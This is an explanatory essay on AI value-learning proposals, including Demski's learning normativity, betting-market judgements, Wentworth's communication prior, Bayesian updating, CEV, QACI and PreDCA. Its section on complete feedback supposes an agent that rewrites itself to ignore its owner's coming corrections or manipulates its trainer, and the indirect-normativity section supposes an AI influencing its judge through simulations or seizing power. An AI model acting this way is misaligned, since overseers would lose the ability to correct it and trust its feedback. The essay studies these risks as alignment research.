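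### Choosing assumptions by the cost of being wrong

Some starting assumptions may be safer to rely on than others, even when nobody can prove them. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applies this idea to aligning very capable machines, where he expects most outcomes to be close to either complete success or catastrophe. He argues that pursuing a research programme that unexpectedly fails (a *false positive*) is worse than ignoring one that would have worked (a *false negative*). Researchers should therefore, in his view, make as few assumptions as they can, and choose the unavoidable ones to reduce the risk of false positives.

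A designer who followed this advice and was unsure whether moral truths exist would choose a plan that works either way, if she had one, over a plan that works only if they exist. But the number of assumptions a plan makes is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A plan might assume only that the adviser is not inverted, but if that assumption is false, the agent does the opposite of what it should.

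## Letting every part of the learning process be corrected

A designer who can't tell which of her assumptions is dangerous could try to make all of them correctable. Every agent discussed so far has had some part that feedback could not correct, such as the marsh agent's pool of utility functions or an uninfluenceable agent's link between facts and values. Abram Demski proposes that a learning system should treat every part of itself as open to revision, including the parts that determine how it learns.

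### Learning to speak without a perfect teacher

Demski calls his aim *learning normativity*. By normativity he means correct behaviour, in the loose sense of what one "should" do. His main example is how children learn a language. A child hears many slips and unfinished sentences, but she doesn't grow up thinking they are all correct. Her parents can't give her a full list of grammar rules, because nobody knows them all, but the rules they do know usually work. They are also better at noticing wrong sentences than at avoiding them. Rules, examples and people's reactions are all good evidence of correct usage. None of them defines it, but nearly every child still learns to speak.

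A program that only imitates text will make typing errors about as often as people do. A child can do better than that, and sometimes better than her teachers. People could tell if a program did better than they do, because they recognise many mistakes that they still make.

Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that a language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of different genres disagree about how implausible a story can be. A program that wrote better than people would therefore have improved at many separate tasks, without coming closer to one ideal. Saarinen has a similar doubt about values. But Demski's example shows that someone can learn a great deal from sources that are all fallible. It also shows that the designer has to supply something like the brain the child starts with, which somehow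 treats some of what she hears as mistakes.

### What Demski asks of a learning system

Demski assumes that no feedback is perfect. A system should therefore accept uncertain feedback, such as "I'm 80% sure that was wrong". This isn't enough if people keep making the same mistake, so he also wants feedback to be *reinterpretable*, meaning that the system can change its mind about what earlier feedback meant. For example, if it learns that judges are harsher just before lunch, it should be able to go back over their old verdicts and discount the harsh ones.

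Demski also assumes that there is no perfect *loss function*, the measure of error that a program's training tries to reduce. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he explains that a designer usually intends a loss function as a rough guide to what is good, but the machine treats it as an exact definition. A designer who instead builds a system that learns values still needs a loss function for that learning, and may get it wrong too. Demski's response is to let people correct the system at every level.

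| Level | What the feedback is about | What the owner of the marsh might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What to do | "Don't drain the marsh" |
| 2 | What is good | "Birds matter" |
| 3 | How to learn what is good | "Don't conclude that I dislike birds because I never mention them" |
| 4 | How to judge ways of learning | "Distrust any method that treats my silence as agreement" |

People can give explicit feedback at only a few of these levels, so the system has to share what it learns across levels. Otherwise it will remain so uncertain about the higher levels that it can hardly learn anything at the lower ones. Occam's razor is one rule of thumb it could use at almost every level, but the earlier theorem about human behaviour showed that the system needs more than that.

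Finally, Demski wants *process-level feedback*, which corrects how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Cohen and colleagues argued that more rewards can't show an agent whether its goal is a healthy marsh or the reward that signals one. Demski points out that a trainer could tell the system directly not to think of rewards as coming from the button that delivers them. The trainer could also reject the assumption that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, since that assumption would make even manipulated feedback accurate by definition. Either correction requires the trainer to see how the system is thinking, and Demski admits that people can't expect to understand every model well enough for this.

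Even with perfect visibility, it is hard to say how the system should learn from such corrections. Suppose it has four hypotheses, two from the same family with a probability of 0.2 each and two others with a probability of 0.3 each. The trainer discovers that one member of the family is manipulative and deletes it. When the system rescales the remaining probabilities, the other member of the family rises from 0.2 to 0.25, although the discovery should have made it more suspect. People can't inspect every hypothesis, so to avoid this the system needs to learn what *kinds* of hypothesis are bad.

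The designer could add a supervising part that learns this from the trainer's verdicts, but then nobody could correct the supervisor. Demski would like the hypotheses to judge one another and themselves instead. How far the system accepts a hypothesis could then depend on how far it already accepts it. Each observation would also change the hypotheses' probabilities twice, first in the usual way and then again because the hypotheses that approve or disapprove of others had gained or lost influence. Demski says it is unclear how this should work and that it seems to conflict with Bayes' rule.

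He does not claim to have removed every premise. "We can't avoid all assumptions," he writes, but designers assume much more than they intend when they choose a loss function.

### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

Demski's first attempt uses *quantilizers*. A quantilizer needs a value function that rates outputs, a safe distribution of possible outputs in which catastrophes are rare, and a fraction. It picks at random from the best-rated fraction of the distribution. Suppose the outputs are plans, one in 10,000 plans in the distribution is catastrophic, and the fraction is 10%. The chance of picking a catastrophic plan is then at most one in 1,000, even if the value function mistakenly rates all the catastrophic plans highest. With those same mistaken ratings, a system that always picked the highest-rated plan would be certain to pick a catastrophic one.

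This protects people from a bad value function, but only if the safe distribution really is safe. Demski therefore wants the system to learn the value function, the safe distribution and the fraction by quantilizing each of them. Each of those quantilizers needs its own value function, safe distribution and fraction, which must be learned in the same way, and so on without end.

To handle all the levels at once, he combines everything into one kind of object, which I will call a package. Each package contains an output, a value function, a safe distribution of packages and a fraction. To make a new package, the system draws three existing ones at random. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third, then runs the quantilizer, which returns the new package. A tree with five such levels needs 3⁵ = 243 starting packages, and one with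 ten needs 59,049.

Demski looks for a *fixed point*, a mix of packages that this procedure leaves unchanged. Once the system reaches one, adding more levels makes no difference, so it can stop and use the output of any package it draws.

Unfortunately, there can be many fixed points, and some of them are terrible. The mix that the system starts with determines which one it reaches. A much simpler procedure shows how. Suppose packages come in only two types, careful and reckless, and each new package takes the type that most of its three randomly drawn parents have. (Real quantilizers don't vote like this.) If a share p of the packages are careful, the share in the next generation is

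p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the careful packages start with a 60% share, their share rises to 65%, then 72%, then 80%, and continues towards 100%. If they start with 40%, it falls to 35%, then 28%, then 20%, and they eventually disappear. If they start with exactly 50%, their share never changes.

The designer doesn't need to know the exact mix to start with, because 60% and 90% lead to the same result. Demski hopes for a similar *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which the system corrects itself and ends up somewhere good. But in this example the procedure can just as easily make the mix entirely reckless, and from inside the system this looks the same as becoming entirely careful, so somebody has to know which side of 50% the system starts on.

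In Demski's scheme, people's feedback is supposed to help with this. The system is uncertain about its starting mix. When someone criticises a package, the system lowers the probability of the mixes that tend to produce it. Since a package contains both values and ways of choosing values, people can comment on any level. The system would have to run an enormous tree many times to calculate the effects of feedback, but Demski offers the scheme only to show that his requirements are not obviously impossible.

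He concedes that it fails two of them, one of which is reinterpretable feedback. Someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities of starting mixes, and that change is permanent. The system may later learn a better way of interpreting people, but this doesn't change how it applied their earlier feedback.

The other is feedback on the whole process. Suppose the starting mix contains mostly malign packages, which select innocent-looking packages with subtle faults. The malign ones disappear after a few generations, but the faults remain. If people later criticise malign packages, the system won't connect the criticism with its starting mix, because the final mix no longer contains any. People could rule out particular malign packages at the start, but the system wouldn't learn to avoid others like them.

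Demski suggests restricting the system to starting mixes that are already fixed points. Nothing could then disappear along the way, so criticism of a malign package would count against every mix that contained it. But he doesn't know how to find these mixes without running packages that might be malign.

The scheme still needs a starting assumption, even with infinitely many levels. Jérémy points out that a system that judges itself depends heavily on its initial prior, and nothing guarantees that all such systems would reach the same conclusions. The designer has still written a single program that turns every possible record of feedback into behaviour, just as a finite stack of levels reduces to one prior. If Demski's scheme worked, its advantage would be that many imperfect programs would lead to the same good behaviour.

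### Whether people could give such feedback

Rohin Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, because when they think about methods in the abstract, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. Demski replied that the system needs to be *able* to take feedback at every level, but people don't have to give it at all of them. Some advice, such as how to reason with probabilities, applies to every level. When the owner criticises a way of learning, she also gives an example of how to judge ways of learning, which is evidence about the next level up.

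Shah then asked why Demski wouldn't settle for five levels if people couldn't give feedback above the fifth. Demski answered that the system should work out what they would have said with a better memory, provided they agree that people with better memories reason better. A system that copied people's actual performance at the higher levels would copy their confusion too. The aim is reasonable, but it depends on people being right, at the levels where they can still think clearly, about what would improve their reasoning.

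Another of Shah's objections concerns the order of feedback. If early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, an early mistake could lead it to ignore every correction. If the order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the system could get better at interpreting feedback.

Demski proposes keeping all the feedback in one pool and restarting the training whenever people add to it. The system first interprets the whole pool in a simple way. It then uses what it learned to interpret the pool again, and repeats this until its interpretation stops changing or the designers decide to stop. Suppose the system's owner once said "Ignore anything I say after today", and later said that she hadn't meant it. A system that obeyed each instruction as it arrived would ignore the correction, whereas one that restarted its training would interpret both remarks before acting on either.

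Shah wasn't persuaded, and they left the disagreement unresolved. Demski's method seems to answer the objection about order, although he admits that constant restarts would be impractical. But every restart begins with the same simple interpretation. If that interpretation is bad enough, the system could misread the whole pool in a way that each later reading confirms.

Shah also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, because a method of interpreting feedback might be good enough without being correctable at every level. His example was the Boltzmann formula, which he thought succeeded mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain. Demski thought the formula would eventually lead a powerful system badly astray, because it treats the most common choice as the best one. If a shared bias makes 70% of people choose the worse of two options, an agent that uses the formula with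 β = 1 will conclude that the worse option is worth about 0.85 more to them.

Shah agreed, and said that designers should replace the formula as their systems become more capable. He thinks they need to be able to notice when a method stops working and fix it before going further, but they don't need one method that works for any system, however powerful. For instance, a system could follow a safe default except in situations on an approved list, which people could extend over time. Shah also argued that a trained system can interpret people better than the formula its trainers used. For example, a language model trained with the Boltzmann formula on people's comparisons of summaries might still learn to understand instructions sensibly.

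Demski worried that designers could misjudge how capable a system was and so rely on checks that were too weak for it. A program that imitates people, for example, may be more capable than its answers suggest. In Shah's approach, the designers are the highest level and have to catch the system's mistakes from outside. That seems more practical than an infinite tree of quantilizers, but it works only while people can recognise a mistake and have the power to correct it. Demski's approach also needs people who can recognise mistakes. Shah was more sympathetic to a modest version of Demski's aim, in which the system should do as well as people could make it do. If people can say what a better method would do differently, they can tell the system, and it will take this into account.

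### Assuming that someone is trying to communicate

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had tried to solve the same problem by giving a system a *communication prior*, the assumption that someone is trying to tell it something. An ordinary Bayesian who receives a message X about a question Y calculates P(Y | X). Wentworth's system instead calculates P(Y | M), where M is the claim that the sender chose X to make P(Y | M) as high as possible for the true answer. M appears in its own definition, so the system has to look for a fixed point.

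Wentworth illustrates this with Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words on the table. Suppose the clue is "blue", and the player could mean either "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water". Taken literally, "blue" fits both pairs equally well. But a player who meant "sky" and "water" could have said "weather", which fits only that pair. She didn't, so she probably meant "sky" and "sapphire". If she expects her partner to reason this way, she has even more reason to use "blue" for that pair, and further rounds of reasoning don't change the interpretation.

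The result depends on how the partner understands the words at the start. If he wrongly thought that "weather" fitted only "sky" and "sapphire", the same reasoning would lead him to interpret "blue" as "sky" and "water". This interpretation would be stable, but the opposite of what she meant.

To use this for learning values, Wentworth would replace the ideal sender with a rough model of a person who *thinks* her message will help the system reach the right answer. A better model would widen the basin of attraction. He also suggests that the system could treat its own source code as a message, because its programmers wrote it hoping to convey what people value. If they made an error that didn't ruin everything else, the system might recognise the error and do what they meant. It would still need a good enough model of the world and a good enough idea of what "human values" refers to.

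Demski agreed that a system should treat people's feedback as attempts to communicate, and said this was entirely missing from his own proposal. But he objected that Wentworth's approach hard-codes one model of communication, which the system could never get beyond. He would rather build a system that can learn at every level, then teach it about communication. He conceded that a system that treated its code as a message might be able to reinterpret even its model of communication, though he thought this would be very difficult.

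Demski can be right about this only up to a point. No one can teach a system about communication unless it already has some way of responding to the first lesson. That way of responding determines how the lesson changes the system, even if the designer doesn't call it a model of communication.

### Updating on uncertain evidence

Demski's requirements also conflict with an assumption in ordinary Bayesian updating, that when an agent observes something, the probability of what it observed becomes 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this assumption. In the simplest form of his rule, an experience changes the probability of a claim A to c, and the new probability of any other claim B is

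P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A)

Suppose an adviser who is right 90% of the time gives the agent her verdict on an act over a bad telephone line. The agent previously thought the act equally likely to be wrong or permissible, and is now 80% confident that she said "wrong" rather than "permissible". Its new probability that the act is wrong is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, instead of the 0.9 it would have reached if it had clearly heard her say "wrong".

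Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, discusses Jeffrey's example of someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, she gives probabilities of 0.30 that it is green, 0.30 that it is blue and 0.40 that it is violet. Afterwards, she gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose she also thinks that 80% of the green cloth in the shop is wool, as is 50% of the blue and 10% of the violet. Her probability that this piece is wool then rises from 0.43 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.69.

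A defender of ordinary updating could reply that she must have been certain of something, such as how the cloth looked to her. Demski imagines Jeffrey answering that the eye processes light before it sends a signal to the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes the signal again, so there is no clear point at which she receives an observation she can be certain of. The defender can still say that a machine has to receive its input somewhere. Demski doesn't think Jeffrey gives a way to build a system without such a boundary, but he values the freedom to introduce evidence about anything, including abstract matters such as how to think.

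The order of feedback can matter here too. Suppose an agent assigns a 40% chance that two acts are both wrong, a 40% chance that both are permissible, and a 10% chance to each case in which only one is wrong. Its trainer tells it to set its confidence that the first act is wrong to 60%, then to do the same for the second. The first instruction also raises its confidence that the second act is wrong from 50% to 56%, and the second instruction raises its confidence that the first is wrong from 60% to 62%. If the trainer reversed the order, the agent would end at 60% for the first act and 62% for the second.

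She can avoid this by telling the agent how strong her evidence is, instead of what final probability to adopt. If she says that her evidence favours each act being wrong by 3 to 2, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the agent ends up about 66% confident that each act is wrong, whichever piece it receives first. This method is called *virtual evidence*. But the agent still has to accept her figure of 3 to 2, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't cover where such figures should come from.

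Jeffrey regarded his rule as one of many permissible ways to change one's mind. For example, someone may reach a new conclusion by thinking for longer, without observing anything. Demski thinks this freedom is important for agents that have too little time to work out everything their beliefs imply. But some patterns of change are unreasonable. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads one-third of the time, or two-thirds of the time. Whenever heads and tails are level, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and the next toss raises one of them to two-thirds. This will keep happening forever. A bookmaker could repeatedly sell the agent a bet when its confidence was high and buy the bet back when its confidence fell, so the agent should notice the pattern and stop changing its mind so much.

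That lets an agent discover that its hypotheses are inadequate even if the right one isn't among them. But the bookmaker's test can't identify bad values, because the bookmaker can't exploit an agent that settles permanently on the view that misery is good.

### When it matters how the news arrived

Jeffrey's rule leaves the probabilities of B given A and of B given not-A unchanged. Philosophers call this *rigidity*, and ordinary Bayesian updating has it too. Yablo argues that rigidity is a mistake when the way we learn something is also evidence about how it is true.

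In his main example, Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and we learn that at least one of the coins landed heads.

| How we learn it | Probability that both landed heads |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows the results holds up a sign saying that it isn't true that neither landed heads | 1/3 |
| We see one of the coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, and the other coin stays hidden | 1/2 |
| We see a coin showing heads on two occasions and can't tell whether it was the same coin, but each person's coin has a 3/4 chance of being one we saw | 3/4 |

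An ordinary Bayesian who updates only on "at least one landed heads" will always get one-third. The difference could matter for a value learner. Suppose it thinks that each of two acts has an independent 50% chance of being wrong. If a reliable committee announces that at least one of the acts is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one-third. But suppose the committee instead picks one act without regard to the verdicts, and the agent overhears it condemn that act but doesn't catch which one it is. Then the chance that both are wrong is one-half.

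The usual Bayesian reply is that the agent should include how it got the news in its evidence. Yablo accepts that there is nothing definitely wrong with this, but he thinks that a complete description of how we learned something would be bafflingly complex, and that we could hardly have probabilities ready for every such description. His alternative, *active conditioning*, considers what the experience might have shown us:

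P_new(H) = Σ P_new(the experience showed exactly ε) × P(H | it showed exactly ε)

The sum is over the things, ε, that the experience might have shown. When we see one unidentified coin land heads, it is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's. Either way, the hidden coin has a 50% chance of being heads, so the average is one half.

The rule also distinguishes between statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances. "Your ankle is sprained" is logically equivalent to "Your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken", but a patient who hears the longer version from her doctor would start to worry about a fracture. If she gave a fracture a 50% chance beforehand, and thinks the doctor's evidence is equally likely to establish only the sprain, which would leave that chance unchanged, or both injuries, the probability of a fracture rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. An agent that learns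 from people's words needs to account for such differences. Wentworth's system would do this by inferring why the doctor didn't use the shorter sentence.

Yablo also discusses a familiar complaint that Jeffrey's rule treats observation as a black box. Once someone is 70% confident that a cloth is green, the rule determines what else she should believe, but not whether looking at the cloth justified that confidence. Active conditioning helps a little because it takes into account what she might have seen. But it needs a probability for each possibility, and Yablo expects her to get these from the experience itself. People often can, but a designer would have to specify how an agent gets them, which is part of what an interpretation rule was supposed to do.

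### Judgements in a betting market

In 2025, Demski proposed treating predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing, which he calls *judgements*. He bases this on *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to claims by running an artificial betting market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price works as a probability. The traders are programs, and the ones that make money can then influence prices more.

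A single trade can be both a prediction and evidence. Suppose a trader representing the intuition that draining marshes is wrong buys shares in that claim at 55 cents. The purchase is evidence that an earlier price of 40 cents was too low. It is also a prediction, because the trader gains 15 cents a share if it later sells at 70 cents and loses 25 cents if the price falls to 30. The system can therefore use intuitions to assess moral theories, and later judgements to assess the intuitions.

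Ordinary evidence is an extreme case. In the market, a proof corresponds to a trader with unlimited money who buys shares in the proven claim until the price reaches $1 and never sells them. Other traders might have less money, or might only keep a price from falling below 5 cents. Demski says traders who buy what they think is true are like collectors, and traders who try to predict other traders are like investors. A market needs collectors because investors can only follow a value that comes from somebody else.

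The unlearned assumption is in the decision about which collectors to admit and how much money to give them, which someone has to make. Demski acknowledges that we give unlimited money to the trader that represents proofs because we, from outside the market, trust it. There is no comparable trader for ethics. Shares in a moral claim may never pay out, so a trader that represents an intuition can lose money only if other traders come to disagree with it.

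Wei Dai objects that this method, like reflective equilibrium, gives philosophical conclusions no support beyond the intuitions people started with. Proofs can bring people to agree in mathematics, but in ethics or decision theory, people with different intuitions seem bound to reach different conclusions, even if the questions have objective answers. Dai thinks it plausible but unlikely that questions about how to make decisions have no objective answers, so he considers it a mistake to build that assumption into the method.

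Demski's remarks on logical induction support this objection. He says, relying on an unpublished theorem, that two logical inductors will eventually trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback. But if nothing ever settles a question, neither has any reason to trust the other, even if one has worked on it for much longer. If moral questions are like this, two markets with different starting traders could disagree for ever without either making a mistake that it could detect. Putting all the traders in one market would produce a single price, but each trader's starting money could determine that price. This problem matters less if the agent only has to learn what its users value.

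### Complete feedback and the problem of legitimacy

In 2024, Demski described a way for people to correct any part of such a market. He calls feedback *complete* if the trainer can add any trader she likes. In reinforcement learning, feedback consists only of rewards and other observations, which can't refute the hypothesis that whatever the trainer will reward is good. In Demski's market, she can add a trader that bets against that hypothesis. She can even oppose a particular trader by adding one that calculates its trades and makes the opposite ones.

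Demski thinks this gives a simple, weak form of *corrigibility*, meaning that an agent doesn't resist correction. If the agent predicts that the trainer will soon tell it to stay still, it stays still immediately and has nothing to gain from avoiding her. If she doesn't want it to stop early, she can plan to say "Stay still from now until I tell you otherwise" instead, so the agent has no reason to stop before she speaks.

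This can't apply to every piece of feedback the agent expects. If the agent could make the trainer say anything by flattering her, it shouldn't treat what she would then say as a guide to what is right. Demski therefore distinguishes *legitimate* feedback from feedback that the agent got by manipulation or that something else corrupted, and people have to teach the agent this difference. The agent accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it has to judge whether future feedback would be legitimate, and it should try to keep that feedback legitimate.

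The trainer also has to find traders that defeat this arrangement. For example, a trader might buy shares in a plan that leads the agent to manipulate her into rewarding that trader. Complete feedback lets her act against such a trader only if she notices it. Demski presents complete feedback as necessary for safety in some sense, but far from sufficient. He leaves open what could be guaranteed about a system that learns from feedback on everything instead of only from what it observes.

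The hardest problem he leaves open is how the agent should treat feedback it expects to be illegitimate. If the agent treats such feedback as corrupt, it may have a reason to change itself to ignore the feedback, but if it treats the feedback as legitimate, it may have a reason to manipulate people into giving it. Suppose the agent has come to believe that the owner of the marsh is being manipulated whenever her neighbours change her mind. She is about to hear from a neighbour that birds nest there, and the agent predicts that she will then order it to stop. She could correct its idea of manipulation afterwards, because it accepts all the feedback it has received. But it expects that correction to be the neighbour's doing too, so it may change itself to ignore her before she speaks.

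## Defining values by what an idealised judge would conclude

The agent would not have to guess whether the neighbour was behind the owner's orders if its goal depended on a judge whom neither of them could influence. A designer can try to arrange this by defining the right values as those the owner would settle on if she knew all the relevant facts, had a thousand years to think, and had nobody trying to influence her. The agent then doesn't need a list of moral evidence, because its task is to work out what the owner would conclude under those conditions. That is a factual question, even if nobody can ever calculate the exact answer.

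The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it specifies an AI's values by pointing to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of describing them directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from an online encyclopedia, writes the idea as a utility function over possible worlds w:

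U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

Such a definition makes ordinary remarks easier to interpret. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the idealised owner would favour draining the marsh or oppose it, and the actual owner says "drain it". If people say this 80% of the time when their idealised selves would agree and 40% of the time when they wouldn't, the probability that the idealised owner would favour draining rises to 0.67. The designer could roughly estimate these percentages by watching people think about similar questions for a month. She had no comparable way to test an adviser's grasp of moral truth. However, she still had to choose whose judgement to idealise and under what conditions.

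### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

Idealising a person's judgment is harder when it requires changing their motives than when it only requires supplying missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

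Yudkowsky's proposal applies this idealisation to everyone alive. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. But those wishes might conflict, and even one person's might be unpredictable, contradictory, or lead to a mind that the person today couldn't understand. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to require much more agreement for acting than for refraining. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. While finishing the essay, he began to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting procedure, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly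 ever agree to stop compromising.

The designers fix whose wishes count, which improvements to imagine and how to extrapolate. The extrapolated people decide nearly everything else, including whether to keep the procedure. They could replace it with a constitution, build a different machine, or switch it off. In a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that their collective volition would itself decide what happens to the AI's code, so it would not be an outside authority for the AI to satisfy.

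Choosing whom to include is already a moral choice. Yudkowsky started with a single collective judge because it could later let everyone go their own way, whereas separately extrapolated individuals could not rewrite the rules that connect them. He also worried that a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated alone, might not lead to anything like a human adult. A majority of extrapolated adults could prevent that, but he admitted it isn't obvious that they should.

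He says little about how a program would find all these people in the physical world. He assumes that the AI is intelligent enough to be taught to extrapolate from information about people's brains, and thinks writing the procedure as an ordinary program would be hopeless. He adds that the starting procedure has to work well enough to answer very complex questions before it can improve itself. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the plan only to designers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

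### Putting one brain into a formula

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a utility function, U, precisely. According to a blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the designer gives a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment where that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. U is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The blogger compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That definition takes one line, and although nobody can count those primes, mathematicians can estimate n very accurately.

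Here the designer fixes the brain, its surroundings and the form of the answer, and leaves every moral question to the person. The designer can pick out a real person without a blueprint of the brain, for example by defining the model as the simplest program that fits a very detailed set of recordings. But the model also has to be right about centuries that nobody recorded, and two programs could fit every recording yet give different predictions of what the person would think in the hundredth year.

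Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. One worry is that an AI might become able to seize power before it could reason about such an abstract definition.

Another problem is that the AI may be able to influence the judge. A judge with centuries to think might simulate the AI to see how it would behave under different utility functions. The AI could then affect her choice through its behaviour in the simulation, for example by cooperating only if she picked one that was easy to maximise. She might avoid this by waiting until she knew how to run such simulations safely, but then the definition depends on her being that careful.

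### Finding the user with a random file

Tamsin Leake's QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") uses a real day in the user's life. The AI first sends the user a large file of random data. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file. The AI's goal depends on what the user *would have* sent back if the first file had contained something else, such as a request for a utility function that represents human values. As in uninfluenceable learning, the AI can't change the right answer, because the day is over before it does anything else.

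One day is too short to settle what is valuable, but the imagined days can form a chain. Whatever she would have written on one day becomes the file she receives on the next. Each file can contain software as well as notes, so she can leave tools for her later selves. The chain ends when her answer begins with an agreed phrase followed by a mathematical formula.

The random file also helps the AI find her. In Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, the AI considers all computable universes and has to locate ours, then one file within it. Even if the file had only 1,000 bits, the chance of another given string of that length matching it would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

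The AI uses pairs of programs to imagine the file replaced. One program separates the file from the rest of the world's state, and the other puts the world back together with a different file. The AI gives more weight to pairs that are short and fast, and to altered worlds whose history resembles the real one. It then looks for her reply in the future of the altered world.

If the programs replaced only a copy of the file on a backup disk, she would read the old file and answer the wrong question. Leake and Persson require her reply to include a code calculated from the new question and her answer, which she couldn't produce without seeing that question. Someone elsewhere might also copy the original file to make the AI listen to them instead, so the AI prefers matches that are close in time.

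The AI will still be unsure that it has found the right file, so it has to combine the answers from different candidates. Leake and Persson leave open whether it should average these answers or use a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective. The choice determines how much influence each possible judge has.

*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* describes the plans of the organisation where Leake and Persson did this work. According to this plan, it is easier to point an AI at files with a causal connection to a human than at diamonds, because nobody has to define a diamond in terms of physics. The drawback is that the user gets the power to implement her values, whatever they are. If she wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would pursue that too.

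### Finding the user by what she caused

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, which inspired QACI, tries to identify the user without a special file. The AI considers which programs the universe might be running, treats people as some of those programs, and looks for its *precursors*, the agents without whose actions it would not exist. It then infers what they wanted from how successful they were. Roughly, each utility function gets a weight of

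2^(−length of U in bits) ÷ (chance that a random policy does at least as well by U)

Suppose the precursor is a gardener who grows a lot of tomatoes.

| What she might want | Length of the description | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomatoes | 20 bits | 1 in 2³⁰ | 1,024 |
| Exactly the movements she made | 1,000 bits | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 |
| No ripe tomatoes | 21 bits | Nearly 1 | About 1 in 2 million |

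The formula deals well with two of the degenerate explanations that behaviour alone could not exclude. A utility function that rewards a person's exact movements fits her behaviour perfectly, but its length lowers its weight as much as its fit raises it. The reversed utility function implies that she fails badly at getting what she wants, so it receives little weight. But these results depend on the assumption that people are better than chance at achieving what they want.

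It also tends to confuse what people want with what they are good at getting. Suppose a man smokes at parties but regrets every cigarette. Suppose also that 1 random policy in 2⁵ would do as well as his when judged by health, and 1 in 2¹⁵ when judged by smoking at parties. If both standards take equally long to describe, smoking at parties gets 1,024 times as much weight as health.

The programmer's mother is a precursor too, since the AI wouldn't exist if she had never had children. PreDCA therefore includes a step that classifies precursors, and someone has to write the test for which ones the AI should help.

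### Letting people supply the prior

Christiano's 2020 proposal, which he called *learning the prior*, relies on people to judge which explanations are plausible. A neural network can fit its training data and then generalise in whatever way comes most easily to it, which may not be how people would. Christiano suggested searching for a text Z, containing background assumptions, that maximises

log P_H(Z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

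Each xᵢ is a case in the data and yᵢ is its outcome. The H means that humans supply the probabilities. They judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how likely each outcome would be if Z were true.

Suppose the marsh's owner has ordered work to stop twenty times, always on a Tuesday when birds were nesting. "She objects when birds are nesting" and "She objects on Tuesdays" fit these records equally well. If people give the first explanation a prior of 1 in 100 and the second a prior of 1 in 100,000, the first is still 1,000 times more probable after the twenty orders. The system will therefore predict that she will object when birds nest on a Friday.

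A realistic Z might be as long as a library, so people would need AI assistants to help them divide up the work. A network would then learn to predict what these assisted people would conclude from Z about new cases. The designers could check a random sample of its predictions against the people's actual answers, so they wouldn't have to trust how the network generalises.

In this scheme, the interpretation rule comes from assisted human deliberation. But people don't fully endorse their own reactions. A claim may seem plausible to them only because they have heard it often, and they would want to discount that impression if they noticed the cause. A designer could use the reactions they would endorse after further thought, but she would then have to specify how they should think, which again means defining an idealised judge.

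### Which idealised self?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value, not on any independent truth. He questions whether such an idealised judge can have the authority that these definitions need.

Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information. No human brain could hold it all, so this version, "galaxy Joe", has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors, and he can't explain its appeal to the original Joe, who would choose a world of happy puppies. Perhaps galaxy Joe sees something precious, or perhaps his values have become alien to the original Joe's. A view that defines values by what an idealised judge would conclude can't settle this by appealing to an independent truth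 about which world is better.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale. Suppose a novel turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. Whether egoism or altruism is right for an altruist may then depend on whether her idealisation includes reading it. She can know exactly how the novel would change her and still not know whether to count that change as insight or brainwashing.

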